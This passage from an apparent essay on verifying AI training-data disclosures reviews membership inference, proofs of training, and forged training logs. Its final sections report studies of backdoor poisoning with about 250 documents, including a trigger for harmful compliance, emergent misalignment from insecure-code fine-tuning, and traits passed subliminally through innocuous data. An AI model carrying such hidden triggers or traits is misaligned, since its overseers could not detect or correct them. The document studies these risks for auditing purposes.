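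Those tests may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to about a billion parameters to run LiRA properly, with 128 reference models per attack. The attack clearly beat guessing, but in models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, its best AUROC was 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Ten passes raised the AUROC to 0.797 for one of the smaller models. Repetition matters for real models too, because developers such as the Olmo 3 team repeat the data they value most.

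The newest results, from October 2026, show that the tests' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. *OLMo-Detect* ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and the best averaged only 0.68. Yet some tests were nearly perfect on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the leading tests on Olmo 3 scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the same collection. Ordinary web pages were much harder to detect. So an auditor might well establish that a developer trained on a particular set of exercises, but she would struggle to do the same for a blog post.

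The most careful experiment so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The Allen Institute had published the exact order of the data in OLMo 2's mid-training, so the researchers could repeat that stage for the one-billion-parameter model with a few documents swapped in. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The institute's own model had the same training apart from the swaps, which made it a nearly ideal reference model.

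Even with this reference, AUROC was 0.767 for documents that were new to the model before it was trained on them once. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test identified 3.8 per cent of these documents, and a version that allowed for noise in each document's score identified 8.8 per cent. Without any reference, the best test had an AUROC of 0.566, and none identified more than 1.6 per cent.

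With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52 per cent of posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. It caught 79 per cent of papers that appeared eight times in the training data, although that figure rests on only about a hundred pairs. After post-training, 89 per cent of the average effect remained, so the evidence was still detectable.

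### Why a high score is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests would not solve the problem. To accuse a developer of training on a text, an auditor must show that her test would rarely have flagged the text if the developer had not used it. The false-positive rate she needs is therefore how often the test would flag the text across models retrained without it. She can't train those models, so she can only measure how often the test flags other texts on the one model she has. The two rates are different because the model may behave oddly on this text by chance, and she could not detect that by testing other texts, however many she used.

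She could still try to find texts so similar to the suspect one that the difference hardly matters. Texts from after the model's cut-off date differ in topic and style, as the Wikipedia benchmark showed. Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but using them limits her to testing material from those few weeks. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of her suspect texts were in the data.

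Another proposal is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. One problem is that a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality. Zhang and colleagues raise a more interesting problem, that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but not on any text from the novels, would still assign the Harry Potter version a far higher probability. The test would then give a false positive for a developer that had carefully removed the books.

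Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers also made it better at predicting papers they had held out. Each token in the held-out papers became about 4 per cent more probable, while training on a paper itself added only about 2 per cent. An auditor without a comparison group of similar papers would mostly measure how much the model had trained on scientific papers in general.

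I think Zhang and colleagues are right about proof, at least for commercial models, but an auditor may not need proof. A high score could be reason enough to ask the developer a question, since a wrong guess would lead to a few emails rather than a lawsuit.

### Testing whole collections

Evidence too weak to be conclusive for one document can add up over many. To test whether a developer trained on a collection, dataset inference compares the average score of its documents with that of similar documents outside the training data. Banaei and colleagues found that this works very well under their conditions, and that the results depend heavily on the reference model. The last column of the table below gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting real use, at a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

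| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Documents caught at 1% false positives, with a threshold per source | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data in the same order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| Published version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |

The first two references require the developer's full training data, and an auditor who had that data could simply look the documents up. The third is available only when a developer releases intermediate versions of a model, as the Allen Institute does. For most commercial models, the auditor would have a worse reference than any of these.

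A larger collection doesn't fix a bad comparison group either. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

The coin toss made their result trustworthy, and a publisher could copy it. The publisher could write pairs of similar articles, toss a coin to decide which of each pair to publish, and keep the other back. A poor reference model would then make the test miss real use, but shouldn't produce false positives. The method would fail if other sites quoted or discussed the published articles, and few publishers will want to write two versions of every article.

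### Planting strings

Randomising something that nobody will read is much easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could hide a random string in the code of each page. Once a model is released, the site checks how well the model predicts the real string compared with the other strings it could have drawn. A test that requires the real string to rank in the top k of N possible strings has a false-positive rate of at most k/N, because a model that wasn't trained on the string can't depend on which one the site drew, and at most k of the N strings can rank in the top k. With 1,000 possible strings, requiring a place in the top ten gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent. The test doesn't require training another model.

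An auditor could check what a developer says about opt-outs in the EU form by planting strings on pages closed to crawlers and testing whether a later model has learned them. A positive result would be strong evidence that the pages reached the training data, though the developer might have got them from someone else's copy.

The method can't help with anything already published. The strings also have to survive cleaning and leave a detectable trace. Repeating one string across thousands of pages would strengthen the trace but also make the string look like the repeated boilerplate that the Olmo team deleted.

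Watermarking hides the signal in the wording instead. The owner writes with a language model that uses a secret, randomly chosen set of words slightly more often than usual, and later checks whether the suspect model uses them more often too. Zhang and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. In a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's, that share would be nearly 300 billion tokens, so watermarking seems more useful for catching someone who fine-tuned on another company's outputs.

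### Extracting long passages

Reciting a text is the most persuasive evidence that a model was trained on it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate of this test as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. An ordinary paragraph could continue in very many ways, so a model that reproduces the next few sentences exactly was almost certainly trained on them in some form.

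Some models can reproduce far more than a paragraph of a book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four commercial models and extracted nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among open models, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 200 books and found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 had memorised most of the text of several. Results like these would be enough to challenge a developer that denied using such a book.

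Failure to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used a Llama 3 model to rebuild *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, but found that extraction worked better for popular books, which probably appear many times in the training data. An obscure novel could be in the dataset even if its author tried for weeks to extract it and got nothing.

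### When a model completes text it never saw

A model can also complete a text that its developer removed from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When they instead deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained model completed about 1 per cent.

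Every surviving passage they looked up had near-copies in the data that the exact filter had missed. After the strictest filtering, many survivors were patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on OLMo 2, found that many memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. These findings are a good reason to distrust short or formulaic extracts as evidence of what was in the training data, but they cast little doubt on extracts as long as a whole novel.

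Liu and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the gap. They took a text of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 damaged versions by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case, and fine-tuned existing models on those. Several models could then reproduce the original, although the fine-tuning data contained no run of tokens from it above a chosen length. A developer who did this could search its dataset for the original, find nothing, and truthfully report that.

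The question "was this text in the training data?" is imprecise for near matches, and membership tests handle them poorly. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. A developer could use these errors in court to discredit an auditor. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in language models. After they changed a few tokens in a training text, tests confidently classified it as unseen, even though a privacy auditor would care about the altered text as much as the original.

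### False inclusions and omissions

A developer might list a licensed archive it never used, to make its sources look more respectable. With a false inclusion like this, the auditor at least knows which data to test. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing how well the model predicts the disclosed data with how well it predicts data from outside the training set. If the archive is public, the auditor can sample a few hundred documents, look for similar ones that the developer can't have used, and run this comparison on the two sets.

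This works less well for the vague entries that developers file. If a developer disclosed only "Common Crawl" but filtered it as heavily as the Olmo team did, most pages in a random sample of Common Crawl would be ones the developer had discarded, so the sample might look unused even though the disclosure was true.

If a disclosure omits a source, the auditor has to guess what is missing. Rights-holders can test their own works, and anyone can test a well-known collection of pirated books. To find less obvious omissions, she would have to screen texts in bulk, and false positives would far outnumber correct detections. Suppose she screens a million documents, 2,000 of which the developer used without disclosing them, and achieves the 3.8 per cent detection rate that Banaei and colleagues got from their nearly ideal reference. She would correctly flag 76 documents and wrongly flag 9,980, or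 1 per cent of the rest.

Someone testing a disclosure by questioning the model can't test for much of the data she might care about, because she has no copy of it to score. This includes a company's private chat logs, the examples its contractors wrote, and the synthetic data it generated for fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues think that challenges to some disclosures may have to start with complaints from data workers, vendors or consumers who know that a statement is false. Such a tip would let her test for one named dataset instead of running an open-ended search.

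A clean result doesn't prove that a disclosed list of training data is complete either. If a test catches only 3.8 per cent of training documents, a developer that omitted a document will usually pass. To confirm that the list is complete, someone would have to inspect the data itself, perhaps under a court order, or check a cryptographic proof that the listed data produced the model.

### What a positive result says about behaviour

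If the test correctly shows that the developer used a text, the auditor learns little more than that the model was trained on it or on something very like it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for one of their models, of which 713 were, and checked whether the model would reproduce them. None of the 713 was extractable in practice. Even for the easiest, someone who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of getting the next 50.

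If membership in the training data doesn't predict that a model will repeat a text, it is unlikely to predict subtler behaviour. A model trained on racist forum posts might imitate them, or it might have learned to recognise and refuse such language, and the membership score would be the same either way. An auditor learns more from extraction, because reciting a book is model behaviour, but she learns this by observing the model, without any help from the disclosure.

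## Proving that a given dataset produced a given model

An outsider who can only query a finished model will miss most undisclosed data. A developer that wants people to believe its disclosure can offer much stronger evidence, because it holds the dataset, the training code and the intermediate versions of the model. Researchers have proposed several ways to use these to show that a stated dataset produced the released weights, and some keep the data secret even from the auditor.

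### Fixing the dataset in advance

The developer first has to commit to an account of the training that it can't change later. It can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives an unrelated one. With a good hash function, nobody can find a second file with the same hash in any practical amount of time.

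Suppose a developer hashes each record in a four-record dataset, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The table uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

| Item | Original dataset | After swapping record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1, a recipe | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| Record 2, a news article | 81c0 | 81c0 |
| Record 3, a novel chapter (later a textbook page) | d27e | 09b4 |
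| Record 4, a forum post | 5e16 | 5e16 |
| Hash of the first two hashes | a7d3 | a7d3 |
| Hash of the next two hashes | 60f8 | c35a |
| Final hash, the commitment | be42 | 17e9 |

A developer sends a regulator the hash of its dataset, "be42", before training. A year later a novelist complains, and the developer hands over a dataset with a textbook page in place of her chapter. The regulator recomputes the hash, gets "17e9" instead of "be42", and knows that the developer has changed the dataset.

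This structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets the developer reveal one record without the others. To show that the chapter is record 3, the developer gives the regulator the chapter and the hashes 5e16 and a7d3, and the regulator can use them to recompute be42. For a dataset of a billion records, about 30 hashes would be enough.

A hash commitment shows only that the dataset hasn't changed since the developer committed to it. The developer could have left a novel out of the committed dataset and trained on it anyway.

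### Proof of learning

To connect the dataset to the weights, somebody has to check the training itself. Repeating all of it would cost too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every developer's training would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only selected parts of the training run. They wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves rather than stolen it, but the method became the basis for later work on training data.

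Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the program takes a batch of records and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss on those records. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The developer saves the weights at intervals, as checkpoints. It also logs which records were in each batch, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate. The auditor then:

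1. checks that the starting weights look random, or come with a proof of their own
2. picks some stretches between checkpoints, favouring those where the weights changed most, because a fake is likely to show there
3. asks for the records used in those stretches and compares them with the logged hashes
4. loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps, and measures how far her result is from the next checkpoint

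The developer can keep its data private until the auditor asks for it. The share the auditor sees depends on how many passes the developer made through the dataset during training. Re-running a random 1 per cent of a single pass requires 1 per cent of the records. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers for 200 passes, and re-running a random 1 per cent of each pass would expose about 87 per cent of the images.

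A verifier has to compare short stretches of training because small numerical differences build up over a long run. Jia and colleagues repeated the entire training of a small classifier with the same starting weights and the same batches. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, the repeated model was 0.955 from the original. When they repeated one step at a time, the difference was only 0.001.

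Proof of learning is designed to stop a cheat who wants to avoid the computation that training requires. A developer hiding its data may have plenty of computing power and be willing to use it, so a regulator needs a stricter test.

### Proof of training data

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the developer hands over a transcript containing the dataset, code, settings and checkpoints. A dishonest developer could invent checkpoints that no training on the declared data would produce, or look for a different dataset that would lead to the same weights.

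To prevent the search for a substitute dataset, they make the developer compute the random seed for training from the data:

seed = H(H(record 1), H(record 2), …, H(last record), r)

H is a hash function, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the records, so changing one character in one record changes the seed and therefore both. The developer can't design a record to push the weights in a chosen direction without knowing when the record will come up or what the weights will be at that point. Choi and colleagues argue this informally and don't claim to have proved the method secure.

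To catch invented checkpoints cheaply, they rely on temporary overfitting. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

If the transcript is accurate, memorisation of a text should jump between the checkpoints before and after the segment that contained it. Checking for this jump is membership inference with an excellent reference model, since the auditor has the same model from shortly before it trained on the text. Testing 1 per cent of the records takes about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training. The auditor flags any suspicious segments for re-running.

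The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. On average, the models' memorisation of a data segment peaked right after they trained on it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training. The test detected checkpoints that the researchers had made up without training, and cases where GPT-2's training had skipped as little as 5 per cent of a segment's records.

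### How little undeclared data the checks can find

The overfitting test can't detect undeclared training data, because the auditor has no copy to test. Re-running the training can reveal that such data was used, because training on the declared data alone produces different weights.

Re-running detected even the smallest additions that Choi and colleagues tried. For GPT-2, they added code from GitHub equal to 5 per cent of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, and for the smallest Pythia model, they added text from the declared source equal to 1/32 of one segment. They didn't look for the point at which detection fails, so the smallest detectable addition could be lower. Still, the GPT-2 addition was about 0.3 per cent of the whole run. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining would be about 16 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 novels.

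The auditor also has to re-run the right segment. If the developer added data to half of the segments, re-running five at random would catch it about 97 per cent of the time. If it added data to one segment in a hundred, the chance would be 5 per cent. She can look for segments where the weights moved further than usual, which a large addition causes but a modest one may not.

| Check | False claims it can expose | False claims it misses |
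|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The developer swapped or edited a record after committing | It trained on other data |
| Seed computed from the dataset | It found a substitute dataset to fit the finished weights | It mixed extra data into the declared run |
| Overfitting test | It invented checkpoints, or skipped many of the declared records | It used extra data |
| Size of weight changes | It switched to another model partway, or added a lot of data in a few segments | It added data evenly throughout, or in small amounts |
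| Re-running segments | It used different data in those segments | It used extra data in other segments, or made changes smaller than the hardware noise |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust that would license training data to developers and check that they had used nothing else. The same limitations would be a problem for the trust.

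The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash the model's own output in advance. The developer of a model like Olmo 3 could use the protocol for pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning on examples, computing a new seed for each dataset, but not for the reinforcement learning at the end.

The auditor needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, and to hardware that can repeat the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that the developer and auditor both trust. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

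### Hardware noise and forged records of training

Re-running the training is inexact because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors add numbers in whichever order is fastest at the time, so two runs of the same program can differ slightly.

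The auditor therefore has to accept small mismatches, which gives a dishonest developer some room to misreport the training records. Each training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different records can have the same average. For one weight, gradients of 2 and 4 average to 3, and so do gradients of 1 and 5. A real model has many weights, and the average gradient for every one would have to match, but only to within the auditor's tolerance.

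*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a developer could deny having used a record by presenting a training log in which other records replace it, a practice called forging. The paper also proves that, for two datasets drawn from the same distribution, the probability that a batch from one can replace a batch from the other approaches 1 as the batches grow. If forging worked in practice, the same weights could have two contradictory training logs, and re-running the training would confirm both.

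Later experiments suggest that forging is much harder than this. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the noise in re-running four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and compared it with the errors left by known forging methods. In two common number formats, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise when the forger had to replace a whole batch. In bfloat16, a less precise format, it was still about 100 times the noise, so an auditor who had measured the noise beforehand would spot the forgery.

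The exception was replacing one record in a batch of 100 in bfloat16 arithmetic, when the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. The forger's results varied a lot during training, and the forger has to succeed every time the record comes up. But developers train many language models in bfloat16 and go through most of the data only about once, so they might have to replace a given novel chapter in just one batch. Suliman and colleagues' results are therefore least reassuring for checking whether a model was trained on a particular work.

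Researchers also disagree about how much mismatch to allow. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues would allow none, because a computer with the same hardware, software and seeds can reproduce a run exactly. Suliman and colleagues confirmed this on identical hardware, but found a small error between two models of Nvidia processor, even with the randomising optimisations turned off. An auditor who used different hardware and insisted on an exact match would therefore reject honest developers.

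Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached forging mathematically. Under certain assumptions, they showed that the volume of data points that could stand in for a given record is at most on the order of:

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here ε is the auditor's tolerance, d is the number of values in a data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model (2 for linear regression). If d is 12 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts this bound by a factor of 100,000. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches might reveal. But the theory treats data as points in a continuous space, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

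Forging the training log seems a smaller worry than undeclared additions to the data, at least if the developer has to compute its seed from the dataset. Replacing a record would then change the order of all the others, and the forged log would no longer match the checkpoints. A small addition doesn't require replacing any records, and the auditor may never re-run the segment that contains it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

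A zero-knowledge proof could remove both the sampling and the need to show anyone the data. The developer commits to the dataset and weights, then writes each training step as a set of equations. For one weight with a learning rate of 0.1, an equation might be:

new weight = old weight − 0.1 × gradient

The developer proves that it knows hidden values that satisfy every equation, and the auditor learns nothing else about those values. In a common design, the protocol combines the equations into polynomials and tests these at random points, rather than having the auditor check each equation separately. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the test would almost certainly expose a false step.

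If the proof covered every step from the random starting weights to the released model, the developer couldn't have added even one extra record. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so there is no hardware noise to allow for. But the proofs take a long time to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes 328 seconds per training step for ZkAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, on an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, also from 2024, on a model with 10.1 million. GPT-2 is about twelve times larger than Kaizen's model, but even at Kaizen's speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months.

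Newer systems save time by proving less of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model and proves only the fine-tuning, which it restricts to a small set of added weights using a common technique called LoRA. The developer commits to a list of data sources, their licences and how much of each it may use, and the proof shows that the training kept to those quotas. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. The approximations needed for the proof make the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

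Those figures would make the method practical for many fine-tuning jobs, but they need replication. The paper's survey of related work includes off-topic material on Wi-Fi gesture recognition, which is a reason for caution. Even if the figures are correct, the proof starts from the public model and doesn't cover the data used to train that model.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) skips proving the training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, and the developer proves that a response came from a model bound to that dataset. The paper reports producing such proofs in under a second and describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This is much weaker than proving the training, and it is hard to see how it could rule out that the model was also trained on other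 data.

Liang and colleagues' system, from October 2026, handles the largest models. It lets a developer prove how a model scores on texts an auditor chooses, but it doesn't prove anything about the training data. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the weights to suit the test. An auditor could use this to get a model's loss on a suspect text, which she needs for membership inference, from a developer that doesn't release token probabilities. She could also test whether the model assigns a high probability to refusing dangerous requests, which is closer to what many regulators want to know.

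| Method | Largest model | Cost of checking or proving | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters for the overfitting test, 124 million for re-running | 1.3% of training cost, plus re-runs | That the segments she didn't re-run are honest |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | The cryptography and its implementation |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | The cryptography and its implementation |
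| Akgül and colleagues | Small sets of added weights | 17 to 31 seconds per step | The cryptography, and whoever trained the public model |
| Namazi and colleagues | A fine-tuned language model | Under a second per proof | The cryptography, the authority that signed the dataset, and the link between dataset and weights |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | The cryptography, for a claim about scores only |

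Liang and colleagues calculated their times by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, so a complete proof could take longer. None of the systems in this table has proved the full training of a language model, and those that handle larger models do so by leaving out some or all of the training.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program from the rest of the machine and from its owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how such hardware can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. In training, the program could hash each record as it loads it and hash the final weights at the end. The certificate would link the data to the weights without revealing either.

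The processor does the ordinary training computation instead of turning it into equations, so this should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Namazi and colleagues also warn of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. An attacker who obtained the signing key that way could certify training that never happened.

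Akgül and colleagues argue that secure hardware alone can't establish which data a developer used. This is true if the certificate only identifies the program. If the program also hashes its data, the certificate can identify that data too, but someone still has to inspect the code to check that it hashes everything it loads and starts from random weights. A large training run also uses many processors, and the certificate would have to cover all of them.

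### When the proof is right and the data is wrong

Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Proofs about training data have the same limitation. If a dermatology dataset labels some melanomas as harmless moles, a valid proof will confirm that the model was trained on those labels without revealing that they are wrong.

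Accurate training data also doesn't guarantee that the model will behave correctly. Namazi and colleagues imagine a doctor asking a model about the life expectancy of breast cancer patients at one hospital, with a proof that the model was trained on that hospital's records. Even if the records were perfect and the proof valid, the model could still give the wrong number.

A verified dataset helps an auditor decide what to test. If the dataset contains instructions for breaking into computers, she can test whether the model will repeat them, which she can't learn from the proof alone.

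## Differences in data that change behaviour but escape a summary

Even after an auditor confirms that a developer's record is accurate and that the recorded data produced the released model, she still has to work out how the data affects the model's behaviour. If she has only a summary, she sees totals and categories, such as the rough number of tokens, the kinds of source and the languages. Researchers have built pairs of datasets that would have the same summary, yet the models they trained on them behave differently. Sometimes the datasets differ by a few hundred documents among millions, and sometimes she could read both in full without noticing the difference.

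### A few hundred documents

Data poisoning is the planting of examples in training data to give a model a behaviour its developer didn't intend. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that its success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share. A share of 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, so large models seemed hard to attack.

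In one study, researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

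Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which would not change a single entry on the EU form or on a California page. Reading a random sample of the data is unlikely to reveal them either. If all documents are the same length, the chance that a sample contains at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of documents that are poisoned and n is the number sampled. With f at 0.0000016 and n at 4,000, the number that people must read under China's rules, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is about 0.64 per cent. Even odds require a sample of about 433,000, which would take one person about four years of full-time work at a minute per document. Olmo 3's pretraining data is more than twenty times larger than the dataset in this calculation. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that scale, which this study did not test, even odds would require a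 sample of nearly 10 million.

The inspector must also recognise the document when she reaches it. China's rules call for software to screen a further 10 per cent of the data, and a sample that large would almost certainly include some of the 250. But the software looks for content on a prohibited list, and a page that ends in gibberish probably wouldn't match anything on it.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly mild result, partly because they could measure it without post-training. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Another of their backdoors made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it, so some planted behaviours may fade before release. A developer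 can't count on this, because the backdoors faded at different speeds and the researchers could not say why.

### Harmless-looking examples

An inspector might find every relevant training example and still misjudge its effect on the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw.

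Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the insecure code for an educational purpose. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, but according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. An auditor who scanned both datasets for security holes would get the same result for each, and a public summary would list both as synthetic code.

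A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give these answers. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is malicious, but writing one for a class is helpful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cites evidence for this from OpenAI researchers, who found a pattern of activity inside models that they associated with a "toxic persona". The pattern's strength was the best predictor of emergent misalignment.

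Inspectors might think to screen training data for insecure code, but few would screen for aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment according to a 2025 result by Woodruff cited in *An Emergent Mirage*. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a question-and-answer site. One paired each question with its most upvoted answer and the other with its most downvoted answer. Both datasets made models broadly misaligned, but the downvoted answers had a stronger effect. Both contain human-written chemistry answers from the same site, so their summaries could be identical.

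The same paper notes, citing earlier work, that fine-tuning on ordinary data can wear away a model's safety training, so the result for upvoted chemistry answers doesn't necessarily mean the answers contain anything harmful. The auditor would still have to predict that a set of good chemistry answers would make the model worse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning leaves even less for an inspector to find. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, gave a model a system prompt (text placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave) that told it to love owls. They had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment,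 a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The subject of the text doesn't matter, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, and the weights that produce those probabilities also affect its answers to questions about owls.

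Part of the signal can lie in simple number frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences. They then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, ignoring the teacher's order. These sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. An auditor could count numbers too, but would need an unbiased teacher's counts for comparison.

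Number sequences are unusual training data, so Gisler, He and Qiu tried ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026). They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects, such as software updates and microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal. When a different model rechecked the accepted paraphrases for the two animals with the strongest results, it rejected only about 2 per cent.

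The comparison group was a copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on paraphrases the same model wrote without the instruction to love an animal. Compared with that group, preference for the animal rose as follows.

| Animal the teacher was told to love | Rise in the student's preference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
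| Wolf | 2.1 |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, so a trait doesn't always transfer. Where a trait did transfer, the meaning of the text seemed to make little difference. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although an inspector who read those sentences would, if anything, predict a fall.

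The experiment by Gisler and colleagues is an unusually direct case of two datasets with the same summary. Both contained paraphrases of the same sentences written by the same model, so the EU form would list the same model name for both. Only the teacher's system prompt differed, and the developer doesn't have to disclose that. The experiment tested animal preferences, which are harmless, and did not test whether paraphrases can transmit a dangerous trait.

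### When clean data makes poisoned data stronger

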